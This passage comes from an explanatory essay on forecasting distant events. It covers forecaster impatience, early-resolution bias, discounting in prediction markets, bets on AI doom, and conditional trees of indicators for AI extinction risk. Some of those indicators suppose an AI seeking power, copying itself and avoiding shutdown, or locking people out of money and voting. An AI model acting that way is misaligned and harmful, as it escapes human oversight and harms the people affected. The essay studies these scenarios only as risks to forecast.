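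The effect of impatience could also be larger than the test suggests. Hoga and Lehmann note that people like to be honest and may not know how the scoring works, and that most of Metaculus' long-range questions had not resolved in time to be included. They don't expect the size of the effect to carry over to other settings. A reader who sees a 36% forecast for an unscheduled event therefore has some reason to suspect that it is too high, but can't reliably calculate by how much.

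### Four possible remedies

Hoga and Lehmann consider four ways of dealing with impatience. The first is to increase later payments enough to cancel the discounting. The organizer would have to know each forecaster's discount rate, and overestimating it distorts the forecast in the other direction. In the example of Alice and Bob, suppose the organizer assumes a rate of 50% and pays 1.5 times as much after the third game. A perfectly patient forecaster who believes the chance is 50% should then report 46%. Payments that grow over time are also harder to explain to participants.

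A simpler option is to reward everyone on the same fixed date. Instead of asking when China will invade Taiwan, an organizer can ask whether it will have invaded by 1 January, and give out the points on that day even if the invasion happened months earlier. A near date leaves out the long-term risk, while a distant one gives people little reason to care. Several deadlines can cover more of the future, but a few yes/no answers contain less information than a full distribution over dates. The organizer also can't delay praise from other people, so someone who publicly predicts a war still gets credit when it starts. Hoga and Lehmann still think a fixed date is the best choice in most areas because it is simple. It also fits well with the censored scores in the previous section, which give a fair result at any cut-off announced in advance.

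Organizers could instead stop scoring and rewarding forecasts. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, but also an incentive to work carefully. The distortion may remain anyway, because most forecasts in the Metaculus test earned no money and reputation was apparently enough to distort them.

The remaining remedy is to collect forecasts as usual and correct them afterwards. This requires a good estimate of how much people exaggerate, which probably depends on the person, the rewards and the time horizon. A correction estimated from questions that last a few months could be badly wrong for a question about general AI that stays open until 2199. Forecasters who know about the correction can also exaggerate more to offset it.

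### Why honest forecasts can look too low

Suppose 1,000 questions each ask whether something will happen within ten years, and every event has a 3% chance each year. An honest forecaster gives each one 26%. After ten years, about 263 of the events have happened, which matches her forecasts. Suppose she has also answered 1,000 similar questions that are only two years old. About 59 of those events have already happened, and the other 941 questions are still open. If a researcher pools all the resolved questions, 322 out of 1,059 events have happened, or 30%. The forecaster seems to have underestimated the risk, although her forecasts matched the true probabilities.

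Lehmann calls this surprisingly-early bias. He simulated 100,000 events, each with its own deadline, and a forecaster who knew the true probability of each event happening by its deadline. Lehmann checked the forecaster's record at ten points in time, using only the questions that had resolved by then. At the first nine points, events had happened more often than forecast. At the tenth, when every deadline had passed, the forecasts matched the outcomes almost perfectly.

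The same thing happens in real data. In August 2024 Lehmann collected 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. Only 35 of the questions (1.7%) had deadlines after that month. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by 11 September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including these 35 questions raised the frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

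The remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline has not passed, even if the answer is already known. This discards some valid results, and it can mean a long wait unless forecasters gave the yearly probabilities that Lehmann recommends. Metaculus already corrects for the bias in its public track record.

Lehmann points out that impatience changes the forecasts themselves and is hard to remove, whereas the bias from an excess of early events appears only when someone analyzes the data and is easy to remove. On questions where only "yes" can come early, impatience makes forecasts too high, while the excess of early events makes them look too low, so an unfiltered record can hide real exaggeration. Hoga and Lehmann removed 35 events from their sample for this reason.

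### The AI questions that resolved early

By 2021, Metaculus users had answered 41 questions about when some development in AI would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters expected. In five of those six, the development came before the date by which the crowd had given it a 25% chance of happening. On its own, this record suggests that AI was advancing much faster than forecasters had expected.

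But many of the questions had long time horizons, and a development expected in 2035 could have resolved by 2021 only if it came very early. An analyst who went through the questions that year therefore looked at all 41 and checked how likely the crowd had thought each was to have resolved by then. The forecasts in that analysis date from a quarter of the way through each question's life. The ranges in the third column of the table follow from the probabilities in the first:

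| Forecast chance of resolving by 2021 | Questions | Expected to resolve | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 30 | 0 to 7.5 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 3.8 to 5 | 2 |
| All | 41 | 5.8 to 16 | 7 |

The forecasts implied that between 6 and 16 questions would have resolved, and seven had. This gives no sign that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. If anything, they may have overestimated it, since only two of the five questions they considered most likely to have resolved had done so. Comments on the site suggested that one more of those five should have been resolved, which makes a noticeable difference with so few questions.

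The analyst also looked at 41 resolved yes/no questions about whether an AI development would happen by a given date. The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, but only 11 did. Surprisingly-early bias can't explain this shortfall, because it would add events to the record. If the crowd's probabilities were accurate and the questions were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would be about 2.5%. But the questions are probably not independent, since a slow year for AI would affect many of them at once, and this weakens the evidence for a real bias. Even if the bias was real, it could have come from optimism about AI as easily as from forecasters' impatience to earn points.

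Some questions were also missing from the record because nobody had resolved them. A user who had written many of Metaculus' AI questions said he would resolve up to 40 overdue ones, but 18 months later he hadn't. Leaving out questions with future deadlines doesn't solve this problem. If people promptly resolve questions about events that happened and leave the others unresolved, events that happened will be overrepresented in the record even after every deadline has passed.

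## Markets and bets that may pay late or never

Prediction markets reward forecasters with money instead of points. The usual "yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens by a deadline and nothing if it doesn't, and a matching "no" contract does the reverse. Together they always pay $1, so their prices add up to about $1. When "yes" costs 30 cents, people who think the event is more than 30% likely expect to gain by buying it, and those who think it is less likely expect to gain by buying "no". Their trades move the price towards a compromise between their beliefs, so readers commonly treat it as a probability.

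This reading assumes that a dollar at settlement is worth as much as a dollar today, which is often false for unscheduled events.

### What twenty years of waiting does to a price

Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 30% chance of happening, the contract settles in 20 years, and money earns 5% a year elsewhere. A dollar due in 20 years is worth 1/1.05²⁰, or 38 cents, today. A buyer of "yes" will pay at most 0.3 × 38, or 11 cents, and a buyer of "no" at most 0.7 × 38, or 26 cents. Since "no" costs a dollar minus the price of "yes", nobody will buy it until "yes" costs more than 74 cents. Any price for "yes" between 11 and 74 cents can persist, because buyers of either contract would expect to earn less than 5% a year by holding it until it settles.

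Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, give the general formula. If a "yes" contract that pays $1 costs p dollars, and a dollar invested elsewhere would grow to b dollars by settlement, people whose probability lies between 1 − (1 − p)b and pb will buy neither "yes" nor "no". Two people will therefore trade with each other only if their probabilities differ by more than b − 1. At 5% interest, they must disagree by 5 percentage points if the contract settles in one year, 28 points if it settles in five and 63 points if it settles in ten. If it settles in more than about 14 years, the required gap exceeds 100 points, so even someone certain of "yes" and someone certain of "no" would not trade.

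Delay also tends to push prices towards 50 cents. If "yes" costs 80 cents and money would grow by 10% before settlement, buying "yes" makes sense only for people who think the event is more than 88% likely, and buying "no" only for people who think it is less than 78% likely. A "yes" contract ties up four times as much money as a "no" contract, so more of its potential buyers drop out and its price falls.

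In the 20-year example, all payments come at the end, but many contracts on unscheduled events pay "yes" as soon as the event happens and "no" only at the deadline. With a constant hazard, a 30% chance over 20 years is 1.8% a year, and the earlier payments raise the most that anyone will pay for "yes" from 11 cents to 19. The most for "no" stays at 26 cents. Wanting points soon has a similar effect on forecasters.

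### How accurate are prices far from settlement?

Page and Clemen tested their prediction on 1,787 markets from Intrade, a real-money exchange, using about 512,000 trades from markets that had lasted roughly a month or more. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. This bias of prices toward 50 cents was stronger when more than 100 days remained.

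Buying contracts priced above 50 cents and selling those below would have earned 9.55% on average in the later half of the data. A trader with a discount rate of 25% would have gained nothing from this strategy, so the mispricing could survive if traders were that impatient. But traders' reluctance to tie up their money doesn't explain all of the prices. When a contract has a year left and a bank offers 5% interest, a trader who cares only about profit should pay no more than 95 cents, yet some people paid more. Page and Clemen suggest that some of them enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price.

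In 2025, Polymarket, where people trade with cryptocurrency, offered a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, report that "no" traded at around 96 cents for months. Read as a probability, that price implies a 4% chance of the Second Coming. But a trader who was certain it wouldn't happen would have earned only about 4.2% by buying "no" and locking up money for most of a year.

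Gebele and Matthes estimated this discount from contracts whose outcome already seemed nearly certain, and then removed it from other prices. The table covers Polymarket contracts in which one side had at some point stayed at 90 cents or more for a week:

| Time to settlement | Brier penalty, original prices | Brier penalty, adjusted prices | Reduction in calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 days | 0.032 | 0.032 | 1% |
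| 30–60 days | 0.063 | 0.063 | 5% |
| 60–120 days | 0.085 | 0.085 | 12% |
| 120–180 days | 0.086 | 0.085 | 12% |
| Over 180 days | 0.107 | 0.106 | 20% |

The Brier penalties more than triple as the time to settlement grows, and removing the discount barely changes them. Prices for distant events are less accurate mainly because people know less about those events. The discount matters more for prices near certainty. Among contracts costing at least 90 cents, underpricing grew by about 1.7 cents for every extra 100 days to settlement. Removing the discount eliminated 48% to 88% of this growth, depending on which discount Gebele and Matthes used. Their average discounts ranged from 3.1% to 6.9% a year.

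These percentages may overstate the role of lock-up. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that the discount includes any real doubt left in the "nearly certain" prices. They also excluded markets in which a high price later collapsed, which makes the remaining high prices look too low. This effect is probably larger at long horizons, because there is more time for a collapse.

*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that on Manifold, where people bet play money, the prices of markets due to resolve in a year gave essentially no information beyond the base rate (how often such markets resolve "yes") a few days after opening. Prices became very informative near the end of the markets' lives. A new market on an event decades away may therefore be a poor forecast even if nobody minds waiting for the money.

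### Interest, loans and investments

The obvious remedy is to pay interest on stakes. In October 2024 the US exchange Kalshi announced a rate of 4.05% a year on cash and open positions (*Great deal. Bad graphic design*). By early December 2026, it was paying 3.50% to eligible users in the US with an average monthly balance of at least $250. It values positions at their last traded price and can change the rate at any time.

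In the 20-year example, interest of 3.5% would narrow the range of prices that traders would leave uncorrected from 11–74 cents to about 20–53 cents, if both the rate and the price stayed constant. Interest equal to the 5% available elsewhere would leave 30 cents as the only stable price. But many traders could earn, or expect to earn, more than a savings rate elsewhere. Interest on the market value also falls with the price. A trader who pays $500 for 1,000 contracts at 50 cents earns interest on only $250 if the price drops to 25 cents.

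Polymarket pays a reward of 4% a year, but only 13 events qualified in March 2026. Most were US elections or questions about whether particular leaders would leave office, and none concerned AI. Interactive Brokers, which offers its own forecast contracts, was paying 3.13% in mid-2026.

On some markets, Polymarket pays a 4% reward on both "yes" and "no" shares, so a trader can buy one of each for about $1 and collect the reward without betting on anything. Gebele and Matthes warn that this may lead traders to demand a higher return on markets without the reward, but they have not clearly seen it happen.

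The best controlled evidence comes from simulated traders. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, ran 400 markets, each with ten traders played by the language model GPT-5.2. The event had a true probability of 5% or 95%, and each trader saw 200 random draws made with that probability. They could also put money into a safe asset or a risky one. Some markets settled in four days and others in two years:

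| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 2 years, 4% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of traders' wealth in the market | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

Interest removed about 83% of the extra pricing error, but that error was already small. Maresca, extending an earlier economic model to this setting, had predicted a bias of about 6 points. The larger effect was on how much money traders committed, which matters because thin markets are easier to manipulate. Traders in a market received equally good information whatever the horizon, so the experiment isolates the effect of delay well. But the language model only read about a two-year wait, and its choices may not match those of people who have to live through one.

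Real markets give weaker evidence. Intrade paid bank interest on balances above $20,000, but Page and Clemen still found a larger bias on distant events. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts traded closer to $1 on Kalshi than comparable ones did on Polymarket, but the two exchanges also differ in their users, fees and questions. A trader's blog post, Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem*, compares two Polymarket contracts in mid-2026. In the market on J. D. Vance winning the 2028 election, which paid the reward, it took about $600,000 to move the price by a tenth of a cent. In the market on the Seattle Seahawks winning the next Super Bowl, which paid no reward, $30,000 would have bought every "no" contract on offer. Presidential elections attract more attention anyway, so interest can't explain all of that difference.

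An exchange can also return part of the stake early. Suppose three candidates are running and a trader holds "no" on A and "no" on B. Together, those contracts pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. Polymarket lets traders in some markets exchange such a pair for $1 in cash and a "yes" on C, so they wait only for the uncertain part. The same method could work for a date question if each year had its own contract and another covered "not by the deadline".

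Loans achieve something similar. In 2023 Manifold automatically gave users interest-free loans of play money against their bets. Users could bet the borrowed money elsewhere while they waited, but they still lost their original stake if they were wrong. A site that creates its own currency can easily fund such loans. A real-money exchange would have to find the funds and accept that some borrowers won't repay.

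A market can also hold the stakes in an index fund and pay the winner whatever they have grown to. *Mantic Monday* considers a bet lasting 100 years. At 5% a year, the fund turns $1 into $131, and correcting a 5% mispricing raises this to $138. Finding shares that grow at 6% a year would turn the same $1 into $339. The index fund compensates bettors for waiting, but gives them little reason to spend time researching the question.

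Traders don't have to wait a century for a bet to pay out if they can sell it to someone else. Someone who buys "yes" on long-term global warming at 50 cents might sell at 80 cents after ten unusually hot years. This works only if useful evidence arrives gradually. Someone who bets in 2026 on who will win the presidential election of 2100 is unlikely to see such evidence until shortly before the election.

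### Replacing one long contract with many short ones

A market can also open a new one-year contract each January. Polymarket followed its 2025 contract on Jesus' return with one on whether he would return before 2027. Capozzalo and Squiffs (2026), in *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return*, report that trading surged after a user accidentally contributed $70,000 in rewards for people trading the new contract, so rewards can evidently attract traders even where a forecast is of little use.

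For an event with no fixed date, the price of each short contract should give the hazard for the coming year. In the 30% example the hazard is 1.8%, but at 5% interest "yes" can trade anywhere between 1.7 and 6.4 cents without anyone being able to profit by correcting it. Compounded over 20 years, the upper figure implies a 74% chance of the event, the same as the upper limit for the single long contract. The buyer of "no" loses a year's interest every year, so splitting the contract does not remove the total cost of waiting.

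The lower figure compounds to 29%, so the short contracts do keep prices from falling much too low. Adding 3.5% interest also reduces the upper limit from 6.4 to 3.2 cents. But a contract for 2027 gives no price for 2040, so anyone forecasting that year must assume something about how the hazard will change.

### When winning makes money less valuable

Some events would change how much the winnings are worth. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on explosive economic growth from AI. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), they win if, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a year, measured from its previous peak. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them.

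At these odds, MacAskill's side should expect to gain if the chance of such growth exceeds 20%. But they would collect their winnings in a much richer economy. If an extra dollar is then worth only half as much to them, the chance has to exceed 33% for the bet to be worthwhile. Someone who infers from the bet that they put the chance at 20% or more may therefore be underestimating their confidence.

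Extinction is the extreme case. Someone who thinks it is 30% likely will pay nothing for a "yes" contract that she plans to hold until settlement, because she could never spend the $1 payout. A "no" contract pays $1 in every future where anyone can spend money, just as a safe bond does, so she values it the same as the bond, and so does someone who thinks extinction is impossible. If the exchange pays full interest on stakes, "no" therefore costs about $1 and "yes" almost nothing, whatever people believe.

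If a market on human extinction pays traders no interest, "yes" might still cost several cents because buying "no" ties up money, as in the market on Jesus's return. That price would not measure the risk of extinction. A trader might buy "yes" hoping to sell it when others become more alarmed, but she needs a buyer who also hopes to resell it, since no one could collect after extinction.

### Paying the pessimist first

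A bet can avoid this problem by having the optimist pay at the start and the pessimist repay more if the world survives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer, fears that AI will destroy humanity. Bryan Caplan, an economist who considers this fanciful, paid him $100 in January 2017 (Caplan, 2017). If AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

If Yudkowsky thinks the chance of doom is q and discounts later money at a real rate r, meaning a rate after inflation, he gains when

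100 > (1 − q) × 200 / (1 + r)¹³

The probability of doom at which he breaks even depends heavily on r:

| Real discount rate | Value today of $200 in 13 years | Yudkowsky gains if he puts doom above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 | 50% |
| 2% | $155 | 35% |
| 4% | $120 | 17% |
| 5% | $106 | 6% |
| 6% | $94 | 0% |

If the bet ran for 12 years instead of 13, the threshold probability of doom at a 5% real discount rate would be about 10%. Over 13 years, Yudkowsky would gain at any real rate above 5.5% even if he thought doom was impossible, because he would have a cheap loan. Accepting the bet therefore shows only a minimum for his probability of doom, and readers need to know his discount rate to calculate it. It doesn't show that he gives doom a 50% chance, as the two-to-one repayment might suggest. Caplan also mentions that his perfect record in public bets impressed Yudkowsky, which suggests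 that the money may not have been the only attraction.

The terms define the end of the world narrowly. According to Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the world has not ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on the final date. A disaster that killed 99% of people would therefore leave the debt in place. Caplan also describes a second bet, in which he paid Greg Colbourn $250 and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030.

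*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet that Colbourn also agreed to. He thought that AGI was up to five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom if it came. The other bettor put the yearly risk of human extinction at one in ten million and wanted extra money to donate to animal welfare. Because their beliefs were so far apart, both can expect to gain under a wide range of repayment terms, so the agreed terms give little information about what a compromise forecast would be.

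### Default and borrowing

The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to repay, and a pessimist who expects the world to end has good reason to spend the money and save little for 2030. If Caplan thinks there is a 20% chance that he won't receive the money even if the world survives, his expected repayment falls from $200 to $160, and his real return falls from 5.5% to 3.7% a year.

Collateral protects the optimist but can defeat the purpose of the bet. If the pessimist has to lock away $200 in cash to receive $100, she has less to spend before the end than if she had not bet. A house works better as collateral because she can keep living in it. When Colbourn looked for further large bets, he offered to sell a rental house if he lost, but guaranteeing repayment still proved difficult.

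The pessimist could instead borrow from a bank, which would also give her money now and a debt that matters only if the world survives. If she can borrow at a real rate below 5.5%, Caplan's terms offer her no financial advantage. Colbourn said that the only loans available to him were secured on cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest with no guarantee that the rate would stay there, so a bet could be cheaper for him. Unlike a private loan, a public bet also draws attention to his warning. But a loan is even weaker evidence about beliefs than a bet, since people borrow for many reasons and the lender may never have thought about AI.

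### What interest rates imply about transformative AI

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses standard economic theory to read financial markets as a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to greatly accelerate growth or to threaten human survival. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and people who expect to die soon have even less. If many people held either expectation, they would save less and borrow more, which should raise real interest rates across the whole economy.

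The simplest textbook formula is

r = ρ + γg + h

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, h is the yearly hazard of extinction, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, g is 2% and h is zero, the real rate is 3%. Raising expected growth to 10% would raise the rate to 11%. Adding an extinction hazard of 5% a year instead would raise it to 8%.

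Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or financial markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. They made this observation in 2023 or earlier, so it does not reflect what investors have since learned from AI progress.

Someone who favors the second explanation can bet against long-term bonds, whose prices fall when interest rates rise. If the 30-year real rate went from 2% to 4%, a bond making a single payment in 30 years would lose 44% of its value. She could collect her profit as soon as other investors changed their minds, without waiting for transformative AI. If they changed their minds only just before a catastrophe, she would have little time to spend the money.

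One objection is that expected growth need not make people save less. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If growth means more of the same goods, an extra dollar matters less to people who already have plenty. But if AI creates new goods that people badly want, such as treatments for aging, a dollar may buy more happiness later than it does today. People would then have reason to save more, and interest rates could fall. The theory therefore needs an assumption about what AI will produce as well as when it will arrive.

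Critics have also disputed the argument about extinction. People who fear a catastrophe may still plan for the futures in which they survive, because their savings matter only in those. Others may dislike debt or be unable to borrow much. These factors weaken the link between belief and behavior, but they don't give investors a reason to ignore a high risk altogether.

Interest rates also depend on government borrowing, central banks and the demand for investment. A rise could come from companies borrowing to build data centers, even if nobody expected explosive growth. Expected growth and expected extinction both raise rates in the simple formula, so you can't tell from a high rate alone which one investors expect.

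The method is better at ruling out extreme beliefs than at measuring moderate ones. A 90% chance of extinction spread evenly over the next five years would add more than 30 percentage points to short-term rates in the formula, so investors in general don't act on such a belief. The AI experts' median of 3% by 2100, spread evenly over the century, adds only about 0.04 points, and the superforecasters' 0.38% adds about 0.005. Bond yields can move by more than the difference between these two amounts in a day.

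## Conditional questions and conditional trees

No one can score a forecast of human extinction by 2100, or settle a market on it, in time to be useful, but earlier events may change the forecast. A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. She also gives a 20% chance that, before 2030, developers will have to shut down an expensive AI system because it has been acquiring money and computing power against their wishes. If that happens, her forecast of extinction will rise to 15%. The shutdown is an indicator, which is an event that would change her forecast of extinction and that graders can check decades earlier.

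### What an indicator is worth

Her three answers determine a fourth. Futures with a shutdown contribute 0.2 × 15%, or 3 percentage points, to her 5%. The other 2 points must come from the 80% of futures without one, so her risk without a shutdown is 2 / 0.8, or 2.5%. If she said it would stay at 5%, her answers would contradict each other, because the two branches would then have a weighted average of 7%. Her risk given a shutdown also can't be more than 25%, since 0.2 × 25% accounts for the whole 5%.

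One way to measure the value of an indicator is to ask how much knowing its answer would improve her expected log score on the distant question. At 5%, she expects a penalty of 0.199. After a shutdown she would expect 0.423, because 15% is a less certain forecast, and without one she would expect 0.117. Weighted by their chances, these average 0.178, so the indicator is worth 0.020. The general formula for this expected information, with U for the distant event and C for the indicator, is

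P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

where D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). Forecasters call the result the value of information. The number is hard to interpret by itself, so it helps to divide it by the value of a perfect indicator, one that would reveal for certain whether extinction will happen. That would be worth the full 0.199, so the shutdown removes about 10% of her uncertainty.

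| Chance of the indicator | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 2.5% | 10.3% |
| 1% | 40% | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 6% | 4% | 0.5% |

The second indicator would be much more alarming than the first, but it is so unlikely that she should expect to learn less from it. The third is as uncertain as a coin toss but has almost no bearing on extinction.

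*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the same formula in computer code, using base-10 logarithms, and does not require the forecaster's answers to be consistent with each other. It treats a contradiction as information, reasoning that an indicator that changed her mind when she thought about it must be relevant. This is reasonable during an interview, but the result mixes what she would learn from the event with what she learned from being asked.

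### Building trees from interviews

*Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute used this measure to search for early signs of extinction from AI. A conditional tree arranges indicators by date, with a branch for each answer and a probability of extinction at the end of each path.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, including around ten minutes to explain trees. Each interviewee estimated the chance of extinction and then described increasingly strong warning signs at three dates, by default 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each sign had to be at least 10% likely. The interviewee also estimated the chance of extinction if that sign appeared. The institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

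A team of question writers then turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions. One interviewee had imagined AI locking many people out of some important part of their lives, as a blacklist might. The writers set five thresholds for this, and meeting any one of them would count as the event happening. For example, AI systems in one country might stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or cut off 1% of the population from their money for a year.

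Nobody had time to consider 75 questions carefully, so eight superforecasters first screened them, spending about a minute on each. Five colleagues who knew the worried experts' views stood in for the experts at this stage. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts each answered three or six of these, so each question received only four to six expert answers. The stand-ins did not represent the experts' views well. A question about AI systems buying goods by themselves, picked at random from the bottom half of the list, ranked second among the experts' indicators for 2030.

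### Which indicators scored highest

On average, the experts forecast a 16.8% chance of extinction, and the superforecasters forecast a 0.25% chance. The table shows how much of their uncertainty the leading indicators would remove on average. "Aligned" here means roughly that an AI system reliably does what people intend.

| Indicator | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response doesn't reduce the danger | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
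| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the main technique behind current AI, doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that has been seeking power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts judge that a pathogen able to cause extinction is feasible and affordable | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
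| AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters seem to care most about visible harm, while the experts care more about whether anyone has solved alignment. But the order within each column is unreliable, because McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions' averages.

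A single person can decide the ranking. One superforecaster gave the second indicator in the table only a 0.5% chance of happening, but would have raised a 0.1% forecast of extinction to 10% if it did. For that person, the indicator would remove 25% of the uncertainty about extinction. The average across all eight forecasters is 3.6%, but it falls to about 0.5% without that answer. The first indicator also owes its place to one strong opinion. The researchers defend using the average because one unusual answer among eight could represent a real minority in a larger group. With only eight people, it is equally possible that the answer represents nobody else.

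The experts' answers suggest a trade-off between how soon an indicator resolves and how much it reduces uncertainty. Their indicators for 2050 to 2070 would remove 5.9% of their uncertainty on average, compared with 0.6% for those due in 2030. This is one of the few statistically significant differences in the study. The superforecasters' averages were much closer, at 1.5% and 1.2%.

The researchers also compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. The superforecasters rated nine of the 13 above all ten platform questions. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, or about six times if one extreme answer is left out. A question about whether a language model would beat people at chess scored 0.00%.

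The comparison was somewhat uneven. Most of the interview questions had passed a screening, partly by the same superforecasters, whereas the researchers chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity, which may reflect only curiosity, as with Manifold users' interest in films made by AI. The experts also rated only two of the platform questions, and they found the one about when machines will match human intelligence the third most informative overall. The study therefore shows that deliberate searching can find questions that matter more to sceptical superforecasters, but it doesn't show the same for worried experts.

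Forecasts based on single indicators can't simply be combined into a tree, because two warning signs may provide much of the same information. Seven superforecasters therefore considered all 16 combinations of four leading indicators, and their probabilities for the combinations had to add up to 100%. Their average forecast of extinction would be 10.7 times as high as before if all four indicators happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did. However, the starting forecast had risen to 0.94% since the survey several months earlier, after two people changed their minds, one of them from 1% to 4.2%. That change was larger than most of the updates the study was meant to measure.

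The process is also expensive, though computers could do some of the work. *The promise of conditional forecasting* describes a small 2023 contest in which people rated indicators without knowing who had written them. On average, they rated those from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 as more informative than those written by people in the room.

### Sceptics and worried experts look for a crux

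An indicator can also help explain why two people disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would bring their views closer. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptical of the danger. All the concerned participants were AI experts. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two experts.

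The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median forecast fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. The project was not the only cause of this slight convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun taking the risk more seriously.

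Lack of effort is not a convincing explanation for the remaining gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarize the other's main arguments fairly well. Together with the institute, they came up with about 250 possible cruxes, meaning events that would change their forecasts substantially in expectation. They answered 33 of these in about ten minutes each and four more carefully. These are some of the strongest with a 2030 deadline:

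| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Uncertainty removed: concerned | Uncertainty removed: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Researchers find a widely accepted solution to alignment in principle | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% |
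| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0.00% | 0.45% |

These are medians for each group. Each group's top crux was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. This may be sensible, since such people would presumably have a reason, but the crux doesn't identify the reason. Some popular topics had no value for the median person in either group, including whether US economic growth would average 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release.

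The best crux for reducing disagreement was the one about evaluators. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated its effect for every pair of one concerned participant and one sceptic. For the median pair, the expected effect was to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The group medians help explain why the effect is so small, since they would stay more than 20 points apart whether or not evaluators found these abilities. If evaluators found them, the median sceptic would rise to 1% and the median concerned participant would be at 25%. If they didn't, the figures would be 0.1% and 23%.

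An event can be very informative to one group without bringing the two groups closer on average. If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's median forecast would fall to 6%, but if they did not, it would rise to 32%. The sceptics' median would stay at 0.1% either way. A consistent forecaster can't expect her forecast to fall on average, so she can't expect such an event to narrow the gap with someone whose forecast won't change.

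The study also reports that any single near-term crux could explain roughly 5–10% of the disagreement. That range seems to measure the share of a person's own uncertainty that their single best question would remove, not the share of the gap between the groups. The median was 5.3% among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics. Choosing each person's best result from dozens of quick answers also tends to select results that are high because of error.

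Rosenberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a nearly perfect crux. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely otherwise. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, which Alice thinks is 1% likely and Bob 44%, so by 2030 they would almost agree. The two groups found nothing comparable. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that this may be unavoidable, because people who had such a question would probably disagree less already.

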